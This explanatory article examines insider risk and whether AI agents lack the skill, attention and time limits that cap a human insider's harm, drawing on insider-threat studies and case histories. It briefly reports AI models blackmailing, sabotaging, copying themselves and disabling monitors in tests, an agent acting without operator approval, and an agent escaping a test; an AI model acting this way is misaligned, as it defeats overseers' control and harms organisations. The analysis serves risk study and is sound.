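# How limited skill, attention and working hours cap the harm one insider can do, and whether AI systems remove the cap

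## What limits a single insider, and why does it matter for AI?

An insider is someone an organisation trusts with access to things it values, such as its data, money, buildings, computer systems and staff. Insiders include employees, contractors, vendors and lift technicians. Most never abuse their access, but those who do can steal, spy, leak or sabotage. They have advantages over outside attackers because they already have the passwords and know how the organisation works. Security specialists call the resulting exposure insider risk.

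Employers use rules to limit the harm a malicious insider can do. That harm also has a cap that nobody designed, because an insider is one person who has a few specialities at most, can attend to only one thing at a time and works limited hours. This cap is the individual limit. It matters for AI because organisations now give AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks using software tools) the kind of access they used to give only to staff.

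### Who counts as an insider

Official and academic writers disagree about whether "insider" means everyone with access or only those who misuse that access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, take the narrow view. Paul Martin once headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organisation shows trust by granting access, and the insider exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that can cause harm. They note that the same definition works for AI if "person" is changed to "entity".

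The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes the broad view in *Defining Insider Threats*, which defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. British officials switched from the narrow view to the broad one in 2023. Martin and Mercer (2025) remark in their preprint *I'm Sorry Dave* that literally everyone is an insider under the new British wording.

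Here, an insider is any person or AI system with legitimate access to an organisation's assets, and a malicious insider is one who deliberately abuses that access. This broad sense of "insider" is more useful for studying limits because a limit applies to honest and dishonest staff alike, and an employer has to write its rules before it knows who is dishonest.

"Deliberately" is an awkward word for software. Martin and Mercer locate an AI system's intent in its design or instructions, and allow that harmful behaviour may also emerge without anyone asking for it. AI researchers tend to use the word "misaligned", which describes a system that pursues goals its developer or deployer did not intend and leaves open whether the system intends harm. An AI system can also cause harm without malice or a hidden goal. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a March 2026 incident at Meta in which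 an AI agent posted incorrect guidance to an internal forum without its operator's approval and an employee then acted on it.

Martin and Mercer use "insider risk" to mean the harm likely to follow from trusting people or AI systems if the organisation does nothing more about it. This risk depends on both how likely a betrayal is and how much damage it would do. One person's limited skill, attention and working hours mostly affect the damage.

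### The limits on a payroll clerk

A payroll clerk at a firm with two thousand employees, for example, has access to the payroll system, which holds everyone's salary and bank details. Access here means the systems, data, places and people she can reach. Her authority is what she may decide or approve there. She can enter a new starter, correct an account number and propose the month's payments, but a finance manager has to release the payments. The same manager supervises her by comparing the payments with the staff list at the end of each month. The employer chose these arrangements and could change them at any time.

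Now suppose she invents an employee and pays his wages to herself. She faces further limits, none of which her employer chose. She knows payroll but not databases, so she cannot erase the log of what she entered. She has to keep the invented man's tax code, holidays and pension consistent with one another, and have an answer ready when a colleague asks who he is. This is concealment work, the continuing effort to keep a wrong from being noticed. She must fit it around a job that already fills her week, and each additional employee she invented would need a story of his own.

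Changing first the clerk's access and then the person in her post shows which limits belong to the organisation and which to her. If she gets the finance director's login, the organisation's limits loosen, but she is still one person who knows payroll. If the post stays exactly the same but is filled by someone who is also an expert database administrator and forger and never sleeps, the organisation's limits remain, while the individual limit mostly disappears.

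In practice, skill and access are not fully separate, because a skilled insider may get around access rules that would stop a less skilled one. In their preprint, Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Some keep their old permissions when they change jobs, which security specialists call privilege creep. Others expand their access deliberately, as Edward Snowden did when he took huge quantities of classified information as a US intelligence contractor. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI insider could also gain access by impersonation or cyberattack, or simply by telling a manager that it cannot finish its work without wider permissions.

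Skill has nonetheless received little attention in the writing on AI insiders, although published models of insider skill exist for human attackers. In the preprint, Martin and Mercer list "competence", an insider's skills and hence capacity to cause harm, as a variable separate from access. They discuss every other variable on the list but not this one. The journal version omits it from the list and mentions competence only as a mark of trustworthiness, where it means the ability to do what is expected, so greater competence counts in the insider's favour. Neither list includes working hours.

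### The argument in five steps

The worry about AI systems as insiders can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. An employer cannot inspect the motives of the people it hires. (Empirical.)
2. It trusts them with access and authority all the same. (Empirical, and hardly in dispute.)
3. One reason this is tolerable is that each person can do only so much. (Empirical as to what holds the harm down; how much harm is tolerable is a judgement.)
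4. An AI system may lack that limit. (Empirical, and the answer changes as the models do.)
5. So the same trust in an AI system may carry more risk. (The conclusion.)

On motives the evidence is fairly good. Personnel security specialists still struggle to find valid and reliable signs of an emerging insider, Martin and Mercer report, and even narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism go with only a slightly higher risk. Timing makes matters worse. Most known insiders turned after they had joined, so a perfect check on the day of hiring would have missed them. (Known insiders may be a poor sample, of course. The most capable ones may never come to light.)

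The argument depends mostly on the claim that trusting people is tolerable because each person can do only so much harm, but there are other explanations. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains trust in people by what can happen to them afterwards. A scientist deciding whether to loosen an accuracy check to make a failing simulation look successful knows that they may personally face consequences. An AI agent in the same position has no career to protect, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but DeBardeleben counts that as repair, which gives the system no stake in the outcome when it acts. He accepts that future systems might acquire such a stake, but a system with a strong interest in its own survival could also have reason to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

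DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual. He does not measure how much misconduct accountability prevents, and he grants that the pressure is often weak. His explanation also depends partly on the competing one, limited human capacity, because sanctions deter only people who expect to be caught, and one reason to expect it is that a single person can seldom keep up the work of concealment indefinitely. If he is right, the conclusion about AI systems still holds, but because they lack accountability. The remedy would change, since keeping an AI system's abilities narrow would not supply the missing deterrent. DeBardeleben instead wants the process that proposes an action never to be its sole approver and auditor.

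A rival explanation is that insiders are limited mainly by their authority, which would make AI systems less worrying. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that ordinary companies can employ people who do not share their aims because junior staff lack the authority to redirect the company to their own ends. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI systems, even quite misaligned ones, as long as their permissions stay narrow and they gain enough from the work. If authority is the main limit, an AI system in a clerk's job is not much more dangerous than a human clerk. But this argument assumes that narrow permissions stay narrow, which depends partly on how skilled the system is at getting around them.

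Whether AI systems lack this limit has to be measured, but much of the security literature simply asserts an answer. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts AI agents with traditional insider threats, which "depend on human motivation and limited attention", and adds that agents can coordinate tasks such as gathering information and writing phishing messages. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it does not establish how much of the limit AI systems remove. That depends partly on their breadth of skill, meaning the number of distinct specialities in which one system can work competently.

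Even if every premise is true, the conclusion depends on two further conditions. The organisation must leave access, authority and supervision unchanged, and the AI system must not be so much less likely than a human insider to betray trust that its greater reach stops mattering. The second condition could fail because an employer can test a language model with thousands of staged temptations, which it cannot do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer think a well-resourced team might evaluate a model in a day. But they also point out that AI systems lack anything comparable to the century of research on human behaviour, so testers are less sure what to look for.

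### Same risk or greater risk?

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network published a memo addressed to the US government, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. In it, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of their human counterparts. Under the official definition, an insider risk requires authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not anyone intends the damage. They argue that AI models in sensitive posts now meet both conditions.

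For access, they cite the US Department of War, which has put AI models on classified networks. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. For actions, they cite experiments in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged work, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere or disable the systems monitoring them. They add that bad behaviour in a contrived test does not necessarily carry over to real use.

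An AI model and a person can both be insiders without posing equal risks. A temp in the post room and the head of IT also both meet the two conditions, but no employer would treat them as equally risky. Pistillo and colleagues allow that AI models may currently be the greater danger, but their reason is administrative. Insider-risk programmes exist for people, and most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". CISA left that gap open when it revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new AI material covers people's use of AI to manipulate or deceive, but not AI's wider role in insider incidents. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), several security executives considered AI agents with broad and lasting permissions the more urgent problem.

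Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to have the potential to be "faster, cheaper and more effective" than human ones (the preprint has "better"). They also expect AI insiders to have more access on average, because organisations deploy AI to get through large volumes of data. They think AI insiders may be harder to catch too, because they can absorb more information than a person, their training data may include every known insider case, and their strangeness could make their conduct difficult to interpret. They rate AI insiders below humans in one respect, which is that most AI systems can act on physical objects only through something else, such as an infrastructure control system, though robots and drones are reducing this limitation.

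They have softened their claim about detection. In January 2025, they wrote in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that AI insiders "will be harder to find". In October, their journal article used "might" instead. "Might" fits the evidence better, because they had few cases, mostly laboratory demonstrations, and conceded that these could be explained without any intent to deceive. Software also leaves traces. DeBardeleben recounts that after an AI agent escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. A human burglar rarely leaves such a full record, although the agent was an intruder rather than an insider, and the reconstruction came after the break-in.

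When an AI agent takes over the payroll clerk's post, how much the organisation has to change depends on whether the agent is a more capable insider than the clerk. If the risk is the same, the organisation can keep the post as it is and extend its existing programme, replacing vetting with adversarial tests and continuously monitoring what the agent does. Pistillo and colleagues recommend roughly this approach. If the agent is more capable, the post's permissions, approval thresholds and monthly check are no longer adequate, because they suited somebody who knew only payroll and went home at five. The agent would need narrower access or closer supervision than the clerk did.

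Martin and Mercer do not quite draw that conclusion. They urge extreme caution over fully autonomous systems, but the preprint's table of safeguards applies most of the measures for human staff to AI almost line by line, from access controls to management oversight. In the table, they match each measure to its AI counterpart by type, without considering whether the measure had worked partly because the person subject to it was busy, tired or insufficiently skilled.

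## How do skill, attention and time cap the harm?

A malicious insider's skill determines which plans can work. Attention and working hours determine how much the insider can do and how many wrongful acts they can keep hidden at once. Researchers have built several models that include skill but have studied the other two limits far less, although simple arithmetic shows roughly how those two work.

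### Models that treat skill as a variable

In 1998 Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher, proposed that organisations judge potential attackers on their skills, knowledge, resources, authority and motives (SKRAM). *Re-Thinking Online Offenders' SKRAM* (Maimon, Hinton and colleagues, 2017) explains the terms. Skills are competence at carrying out an attack, while knowledge is familiarity with attack methods and the target's systems. Authority means access to buildings or systems, not the right to approve things. Time counts as a resource, alongside money, hardware and software, but the model does not list attention.

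SKRAM is a checklist, with no rule for weighing a lot of one element against a little of another. Parker acknowledges that attackers become more dangerous as they learn, and much more so when they work together. Maimon and colleagues object to his account of why people attack. They say he ignores personality and background, and treats goals such as money or revenge as motives for crime when people can pursue both legally. But they keep skills, knowledge and resources in their own version of SKRAM.

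Parker's model covers outsiders as well as insiders, but in 2000 Brad Wood of the research institute SRI International proposed one for insiders alone. *A preliminary model of end user sophistication for insider threat prediction* (Magklaras and Furnell, 2005) summarises Wood's model as assuming that a knowledgeable insider has the skill to attack, but usually only systems they know very well. Wood reasoned that such a person would rather attack something familiar than learn something new. The limit is therefore partly a matter of preference, so an insider with enough patience could overcome it. Wood had no data for the assumption and invited others to challenge it.

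Parker described a similar pattern in the National Institute of Justice's *Computer Crime*, a manual he wrote for American investigators in 1989. He advised that data entry clerks mostly keep to their own work areas and are unlikely to tamper with programs unless someone helps them. Programmers are just as unlikely to enter the data entry section, though managers often cross such lines. He based his profile of suspects partly on interviews with about 100 perpetrators, and warned that the group was too small to be conclusive. It also included only people who had been found out. Magklaras and Furnell's 2002 framework likewise expected ordinary users to abuse the applications they already run, and considered system administrators and programmers a wider threat.

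Three years later they put a number on skill. Their threat score for a user is a sum of nine parts:

threat score = role + sensitive files + hardware + administration tools + critical utilities + sophistication + file operations + program execution + network traffic

The first five parts describe the user's post and access, and each is worth up to 6 points. Sophistication, meaning skill with computers, is worth up to 12. File operations and program execution are worth up to 18 each, and network traffic up to 20. Magklaras and Furnell intend the total to range from 0 to 100, in proportion to the probability of misuse, although their published weights add up to 98. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a system administrator can change them.

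The 12 points for sophistication come from three measures:

- **Breadth, up to 6 points.** Software counts how many different programs the user runs in a session and averages this over 20 sessions. The user gets 1, 3 or 6 points, depending on how that average compares with those of novices and ordinary users.
- **Depth, up to 3 points.** Each program has a rating of 0.75, 1.5 or 3 according to how much knowledge it takes to use, so a compiler rates above a word processor. The user's score is the average.
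- **Use of the machine, up to 3 points.** Heavy use of the processor, heavy use of memory and having many programs open at once earn up to a point each.

The ideas of breadth and depth came from an earlier interview study of 31 employees, which also included a third element, "finesse", or ingenuity in solving problems. Magklaras and Furnell dropped finesse because they saw no way to measure it automatically. Their measure therefore omits ingenuity, which may be what a malicious insider needs most.

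They tried the measure for four months on 60 users of a UNIX server at a scientific centre in Oslo. Beforehand, they used job and experience to sort the users into three equal groups: advanced, ordinary and novice. Advanced users had about twice as many programs open at once as ordinary users, and four times as many as novices. Individual measures such as memory use overlapped between the groups, but the combined scores did not. Novices scored 1.4 to 4.7, ordinary users 5.4 to 9.7 and advanced users 10 to 11.9.

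This result is weaker than it looks, because Magklaras and Furnell chose the number of points for breadth partly to reduce the overlap and set the boundaries between groups using the same 60 people. Those choices produced some of the separation. They also didn't check whether high scorers misuse systems more often. The trial suggests that software can tell an experienced user from a beginner, but it doesn't show that 12 is the right number of points.

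Adding the parts together also misjudges plans with several necessary steps. A user with no skill loses only 12 points, which wider access can make up for, but in such a plan access to one system does not make up for incompetence at the next step. Adding is reasonable for simple harms. A payroll clerk, for example, needs hardly any skill to email everyone's salary details to a newspaper.

### Why a specialist struggles with a long plan

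Suppose the payroll clerk's scheme to pay invented employees takes five steps, each requiring a different speciality. She has to enter the employees convincingly, forge their identity papers, alter the database log, talk the finance manager out of the monthly check, and move the money without alerting a bank. As an illustration, suppose that she has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step, because she specialises in payroll, and a 0.3 chance at each of the others. If the steps are independent, her chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.7%.

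Suppose a generalist held the same post, slightly worse at payroll but with a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each step. The generalist's chance of completing all five steps would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is 45 times the specialist's chance. The specialist does better only if the plan has a single step.

| Steps in the plan | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 64% |
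| 3 | 8% | 51% |
| 4 | 2% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 33% |

More practice at payroll would hardly help the clerk. Perfecting that step would raise her overall chance of success from 0.73% to 0.81%, whereas raising her chance at any one of the other steps from 0.3 to 0.6 would double it. To match the generalist, she would need a chance of about 0.78 at all four of her weak steps. Even 0.3 may be too high, because someone who has never used a database might have no chance of altering its log, in which case the whole plan would have no chance of succeeding.

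Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the same multiplication to help explain why wages and output differ so much between rich and poor countries. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

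Here n is the number of tasks, and each q is the skill of the worker on one task, measured as the share of the product's value that the worker is expected to preserve. k is the amount of capital, the exponent a governs how much capital contributes, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Similarly, the clerk cannot substitute several poor forged passports for one convincing one.

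A firm in Kremer's model can hire skilled people for every task, and in equilibrium firms group workers of similar skill, but a lone insider has to do every task personally. Kremer also finds that more skilled workers use more complex technologies, which involve more tasks. If this carries over to crime, broad skill would improve an insider's odds on a given plan and make longer plans worth attempting.

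His definition of skill also allows for partial failure. A q of 0.3 can mean a 30% chance of perfect work, or work that always keeps 30% of the value. On the second reading, the clerk would reliably steal a tiny fraction of the money instead of very occasionally stealing all of it. The employer's average loss is the same, but the worst case is much milder.

The independence assumption matters more. Kremer assumes that different workers make mistakes independently, which is less plausible when one nervous person does everything. Steps may also succeed together because the same lax finance department makes all of them easier. If success at the hardest step guaranteed success at all the others, the plan would be as likely to work as that step. The specialist's chance would then be 30% and the generalist's 80%, so the generalist's advantage would shrink from 45 times to less than three. But one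 step can also make another harder, for example if altering the log prompts somebody to look at the payroll.

The calculation also allows the insider only one attempt at each step. In one version of Kremer's model, people work in sequence and catch mistakes before wasting more effort on a spoiled product. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. An insider who can check the work in private has a similar advantage. The clerk can throw away a bad forgery and start again, but she cannot take back a clumsy conversation with the finance manager.

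Suppose, then, that she keeps trying at each step until she either succeeds or someone notices a failure. Call her chance of success on each attempt p, and the chance that someone notices a failed attempt d. Each attempt ends the step in success with probability p and in exposure with probability (1 − p) × d. Otherwise she tries again. Her chance of eventually completing the step is therefore

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

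Multiplying this across the five steps gives the following results.

| Chance that someone notices a failed attempt | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 55% |
| 10% | 43% | 88% |

A specialist with little skill outside payroll becomes a serious threat when failures go unnoticed, because she can succeed by trying repeatedly. Her lack of skill protects the employer mainly when the employer catches botched attempts. This scenario still favors her, since it assumes that she has unlimited time and that her colleagues learn nothing from a failed attempt.

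### Why few people have five specialities

People rarely master five specialities, because each takes a long time to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2005) studied this problem among inventors. He points out that parents can't leave their children an education as easily as a house, so each person has to learn everything afresh, at a limited rate and within a limited life. As knowledge grows, newcomers have to study longer or settle for a narrower field.

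Jones pictures knowledge as a circle, with different subjects at different points around it. An inventor chooses a place on the circle and a breadth b, the share of the circle to master. If the depth of knowledge is D, the education costs (b × D) raised to some positive power, so the same breadth costs more as knowledge deepens. Ideas then arrive at random, and each requires a certain breadth of expertise. An inventor with at least that breadth can carry out the idea alone, while anyone else needs partners. His example is the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and Stan Mazor helped to develop in theory. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin supplied the missing expertise.

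To test the model, Jones combined patent records with the ages of 55,000 inventors. Age at first innovation, which he used as a proxy for length of education, rose by 0.6 years per decade. The average size of American teams grew by 17% per decade and his measure of specialisation by 6%. These trends held across a wide range of technologies. Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialised, in fields where each patent drew on more knowledge, which a general fashion for teamwork would not explain.

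Inventors are an imperfect guide to insiders. They work at the edge of what anyone knows, whereas forging a payslip or editing a log may need only ordinary competence. In Jones's model, people also choose how much to specialise by weighing the cost of more education against the income it brings. Some breadth is scarce because it would not earn enough to justify the education, and a malicious insider might weigh the benefits differently. New ideas can also replace or simplify old ones, so Jones leaves open whether they always add to the burden of knowledge. An insider who uses a ready-made tool skips some of the learning that its designer had to do. Jones's figures make it plausible that few employees could carry out all five of the clerk's steps to a professional standard, but they do not show how many could do them passably.

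An inventor who lacks a speciality can find a partner who has it, and Jones assumes for simplicity that forming a team costs nothing. Looking for partners is a considerable risk for a malicious insider, because anyone they approach may report them. Suppose the clerk recruits four other specialists, so that someone with a 0.9 chance of success handles each step. Their skills give the plan a 59% chance of success, compared with 33% for the generalist working alone. But all four recruits must keep quiet. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, the team's overall chance falls to 24%. The team does better than the generalist only if each recruit is at least 86% likely to keep quiet.

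Many insiders have taken that risk. The National Institute of Justice manual reports collusion in half of 669 known cases of computer abuse. Parker's main explanation is that computer crime takes more knowledge and access than one person usually has. Often a technician did the technical part and someone outside the computer department turned it into money. We can't tell from this figure how often the insider lacked skill, because Parker groups knowledge with access and because crimes with several participants may be more likely to be discovered. He found no collusion between programmers and computer operators, and thought this was probably because they got on so badly.

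### How attention and working hours limit an insider

Suppose an insider copies a million pages of internal documents with 300 words on each. At 238 words a minute, a plausible pace for an adult, reading them all would take about 21,000 hours. That is more than ten years of full-time reading, at 2,000 hours a year. An insider who read for ten hours a week while doing their job would need about forty years.

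Limited reading time restricts what the insider can do with the documents much more than it restricts taking them. Copying a million files can be quick, and the insider can pass them on unread to a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service with its own staff to read them. Reading time matters when the insider personally has to understand the material, for example to find a colleague to blackmail or a merger to trade on. A keyword search can shorten the reading. If it cuts the pile to 1%, the remaining 10,000 pages take 210 hours to read, or 21 weeks of spare time. But choosing the search terms takes some knowledge of the subject.

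Concealment is harder to shorten because it continues for as long as the wrongdoing does. If the payroll clerk maintains 200 false entries and each needs ten minutes a week, she spends about 33 hours of a forty-hour week on them, which leaves less than seven for the work her employer expects to see. She also has to be at work to maintain them, which is why some employers make staff in sensitive posts take time off.

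More realistically, she might be able to spare five hours a week without anyone noticing, enough for 30 entries at ten minutes each. If each invented employee is paid £2,000 a month, her theft levels off at £60,000 a month, compared with £400,000 for 200 of them. She could raise the 30 salaries, but unusually large ones attract questions.

Attention is a separate limit, and total hours understate the difficulty, because she cannot choose when people ask questions. Suppose each false entry prompts one query a year, at a random moment in a working year of 2,000 hours, and each query takes up the next hour. With 50 entries, about once a year a query would arrive while she was still dealing with the previous one. With 200 entries, this would happen about 19 times a year. Quadrupling the entries only quadruples the time spent answering queries, but it produces roughly fifteen times as many clashes.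 She can put some people off, but an auditor who gets no answer may start looking at other entries.

All these figures assume that somebody checks the payroll and that each false entry takes ten minutes of upkeep. If nobody checks, an entry may need no upkeep. The need for concealment mainly limits people who want to keep both the proceeds and their job. It doesn't limit someone who does the damage all at once and doesn't mind being found out afterwards, such as an employee who wipes a server as they leave.

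Skill can also save time. If the clerk could write a program that cut the upkeep to one minute per entry, all 200 would take her just over three hours a week, less than the five she can spare. But she would have to find time to learn programming, and she would also have to hide the program.

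## Has lack of skill really held insiders back?

Real malicious insiders have seldom needed a plan like the payroll clerk's five-step one, which would probably fail because she has only one speciality. Most of those who came to investigators' attention used their everyday work systems in the ordinary way, but for a dishonest purpose. If causing harm is usually that easy, lack of skill can't be what kept it down, and the only remaining individual limits would be attention and working hours.

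*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) describes an American accountant who carried out a version of the clerk's scheme with hardly any of its difficult steps. She had sole responsibility for the accounts of a staffing agency that her supervisor owned, so she had no monthly check to get around. She put an invented employee on the payroll, collected the wages for six years and also wrote herself fraudulent cheques, taking more than $100,000 in all. The supervisor discovered the theft only while preparing to buy a house, when she noticed that a large amount of cash was missing.

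### The evidence that insiders need little skill

The best-known figures come from joint reports by the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The first, *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), examined 23 incidents carried out by 26 insiders at banks and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen incidents involved fraud, four theft of intellectual property and four sabotage.

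The researchers found the cases in news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's computer fraud investigations. Using investigators' reports, court records and interviews, they worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. For each case they answered several hundred set questions, including some about the insider's technical expertise.

In 87% of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. They used a script or program in only 9%, and there was no evidence that anyone had scanned a system for weaknesses beforehand. Many took advantage of lax procedures, such as overrides that staff had permission to use. Only 23% of the insiders had technical jobs, and at least 39% did not know what technical security measures their employer had.

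Randazzo and colleagues give two inconsistent counts of technical staff and don't explain the difference. Their figure of 23 per cent of 26 people comes to six, but they also write that the four sabotage cases were the work of "the only four insiders who were employed in technical positions". On either count, technical staff committed all the sabotage. If there were six, the other two must have committed fraud or theft.

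A second report, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), used the same methods to examine 49 incidents of sabotage, in which the insider mainly wanted to damage an organisation or harm a particular person. This time, 86% of the insiders held, or had held, technical posts, most often as system administrators or programmers. Even so, 61% used only unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary user commands or exploiting poor physical security. One city employee, passed over for promotion to finance director, deleted files from his own computer and a colleague's the day before the new director started. The other 39% used at least one more sophisticated method, such as a script, a hacking toolkit or a scan for weaknesses.

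Later CERT studies found much the same. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Programming Techniques Used as an Insider Attack Tool*, counted only 15 cases involving programming techniques among more than 200 in CERT's database, and most of the 15 were sabotage. Some of these insiders relied on other people's skill. A salesman installed a keystroke-recording program that an accomplice at a rival firm had emailed him, and a computer technician used a virus he had downloaded from the internet.

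Cummings and colleagues studied 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, all from 2005 or later. Only six of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical post, and four of those six needed no technical methods.

### Why simple crimes prove less than they seem to

These figures show that little skill was enough for the crimes insiders committed, but not how many other crimes insiders gave up or never considered because they lacked the skill.

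Suppose there are 100 malicious insiders, of whom 60 would prefer a complicated plan, but only 10 of those 60 could carry one out. If the other 50 settle for something simple, investigators will find 90 simple crimes and 10 complicated ones. They would find the same numbers if only 10 insiders had wanted a complicated plan and lack of skill had stopped none of them. A high share of simple crimes could therefore mean that lack of skill held back many insiders or none.

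Motive also helps explain the pattern. In the banking study, 81% of the insiders wanted money, and even a skilled programmer has no reason to write a program to steal money that an ordinary transfer would get them. Cummings and colleagues advise employers to assume that dishonest staff will exploit the easiest weaknesses first. If they are right, simple crimes partly reflect weak defences, and skill would matter more if employers closed the easy routes.

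The researchers could also study only detected and reported cases. Randazzo and colleagues warn that they can say nothing about unknown cases, and Keeney and colleagues give a similar warning. Employers may not report a case because they fear bad publicity or legal liability, or think the loss is too small to justify a prosecution. Almost all the insiders in the 2012 study had criminal convictions. Cummings and colleagues accept that this may have skewed their sample towards cases that employers had a strong reason to pursue, such as those with large losses or a good chance of recovering the money.

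This selection could make insiders look less or more skilled than they are. A fraudster who covers their tracks expertly is less likely to appear in the sample. But the researchers also left out many of the least skilled crimes, because every case had to involve misuse of computers or data. Cummings and colleagues, for example, excluded simple thefts from cash drawers.

The problem is probably smaller for sabotage, because a wiped server is hard to overlook. In the 2005 study, most incidents were discovered because somebody noticed that data had changed or a system had stopped working. A skilled saboteur could still escape notice by making the damage look like an ordinary fault.

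Harms that nobody had the skill to attempt leave no record, so failed attempts are the closest evidence available. Cappelli and colleagues describe a system administrator who feared being laid off and hid code on his employer's servers that would wipe critical data from more than 70 of them on his next birthday. The attack could have endangered the health of the organisation's customers, but a programming error stopped the code from working. He allegedly corrected the error about six months later and reset the code for his following birthday. A few months before that date, a colleague investigating a system error found the code and disabled it.

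His employer found the code during the extra months his mistake gave it. A better programmer would probably have succeeded the first time. This is only one case, though, and nobody can tell how many similar failures went unnoticed.

### Skill or access?

Technical staff made up 23% of the insiders in the banking study and 86% of those in the sabotage study. This may be because sabotage takes technical skill and fraud does not, but the mix of industries could also explain some of the difference. In the sabotage study, 63% of the organisations were in information and telecommunications, where many employees hold technical posts. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how far technical staff were over-represented among the saboteurs.

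Technical jobs also bring access. Employers gave 57% of the saboteurs system administrator access when they hired them, and another 33% some other privileged access. People with such access can do serious harm without any special skill. One lead developer held the only copy of the source code for an application that his employer relied on. After a demotion he wiped his laptop, and his employer took several months to recover the code from him.

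Cases where saboteurs had lost their access help a little to separate the two explanations. Only 43% of saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Another 31% attacked after their employers had disabled their access. Keeney and colleagues think these insiders' knowledge of the organisation's technology and procedures helped them. Of the 28 saboteurs whose coding ability the researchers could establish, 86% could write code or scripts.

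But getting back in did not necessarily take skill. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on this, the employer had not changed shared passwords when somebody left, so a former employee who remembered one could get in.

Skill mattered more when a saboteur wanted to destroy a lot at once, or to do it after leaving the job. Randazzo and colleagues describe an employee of a financial firm who planted a logic bomb, malicious code set to run at a chosen time or event, and then resigned in a dispute over his bonus. The code deleted 10 billion files from more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. Deleting the files by hand would have taken far longer, giving his coworkers time to intervene.

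In one of the costliest acts of sabotage, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer used both skill and access to carry out a plan with several steps. He had built the company's computer network and managed it alone. He moved the software that controlled production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for mistreating his co-workers, a logic bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

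In what appears to be the same case, Cappelli and colleagues report that the administrator had tested the logic bomb three times on the company's network. Nobody stopped him, so he could practise until it worked. His access let him gather the software in one place, but he needed programming skill to destroy it after he had left.

### Do more skilled insiders do more damage?

For fraud, Cummings and colleagues compared the losses caused by non-managers in different jobs.

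| Type of job | Number of people | Average loss | Average length of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | $472,096 | 41 months |
| Customer service | 14 | $191,338 | 10 months |
| Technical | 4 | $104,430 | 26 months |
| Analysis | 3 | $54,785 | 20 months |

Accounting staff caused more than four times the losses that technical staff did. If computer skill were the main limit on fraud, technical staff should have caused the largest losses. The groups are tiny, so one unusual case could change an average a lot, but Cummings and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Accounting staff could transfer money, and they were often also responsible for spotting improper transfers.

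This kind of fraud also requires a skill, accountancy, but the studies mostly measure skill with computers. They provide much less evidence about whether an insider could forge documents, deceive an auditor or master a second profession, which are the abilities that a broader range of skills would add.

Managers' frauds caused a median loss of $200,106 and lasted 33 months on average, compared with $112,188 and 18 months for other staff. Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers could continue for longer because they had better access to information and less supervision. Neither advantage depends on greater skill.

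Technical skill did make some frauds possible. A lead software developer at a credit card company guessed a colleague's password and installed a backdoor to bypass the checks in the firm's rewards program. He linked his own accounts to those of large corporate customers and collected about 46 million points. He converted points into $300,000 in cash before the company's investigators caught him. A customer service clerk could hardly have done this, but the scheme brought in less than the average accounting fraud.

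If fraudsters often lacked a skill they needed, we might expect many to recruit someone who had it. But only 16% of the frauds in the 2012 study involved collusion, and only one involved collusion with another insider. In 1989, when using a computer was itself a speciality, the National Institute of Justice reported collusion in half of computer abuse cases. The 16% figure suggests that most of the fraudsters in the 2012 study could manage alone, though it may also mean that people who needed a partner were afraid to ask and gave up.

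### The trader who wrote the audit software

Randazzo and colleagues also describe a currency trader who could program, a rare combination of skills. He had studied computer science as a secondary subject at college and wrote much of the software that his organisation used to record, confirm and audit trades. He designed it to conceal his illegal trades and kept adding new ways to hide them. The researchers judged that auditors had almost no chance of detecting what he was doing.

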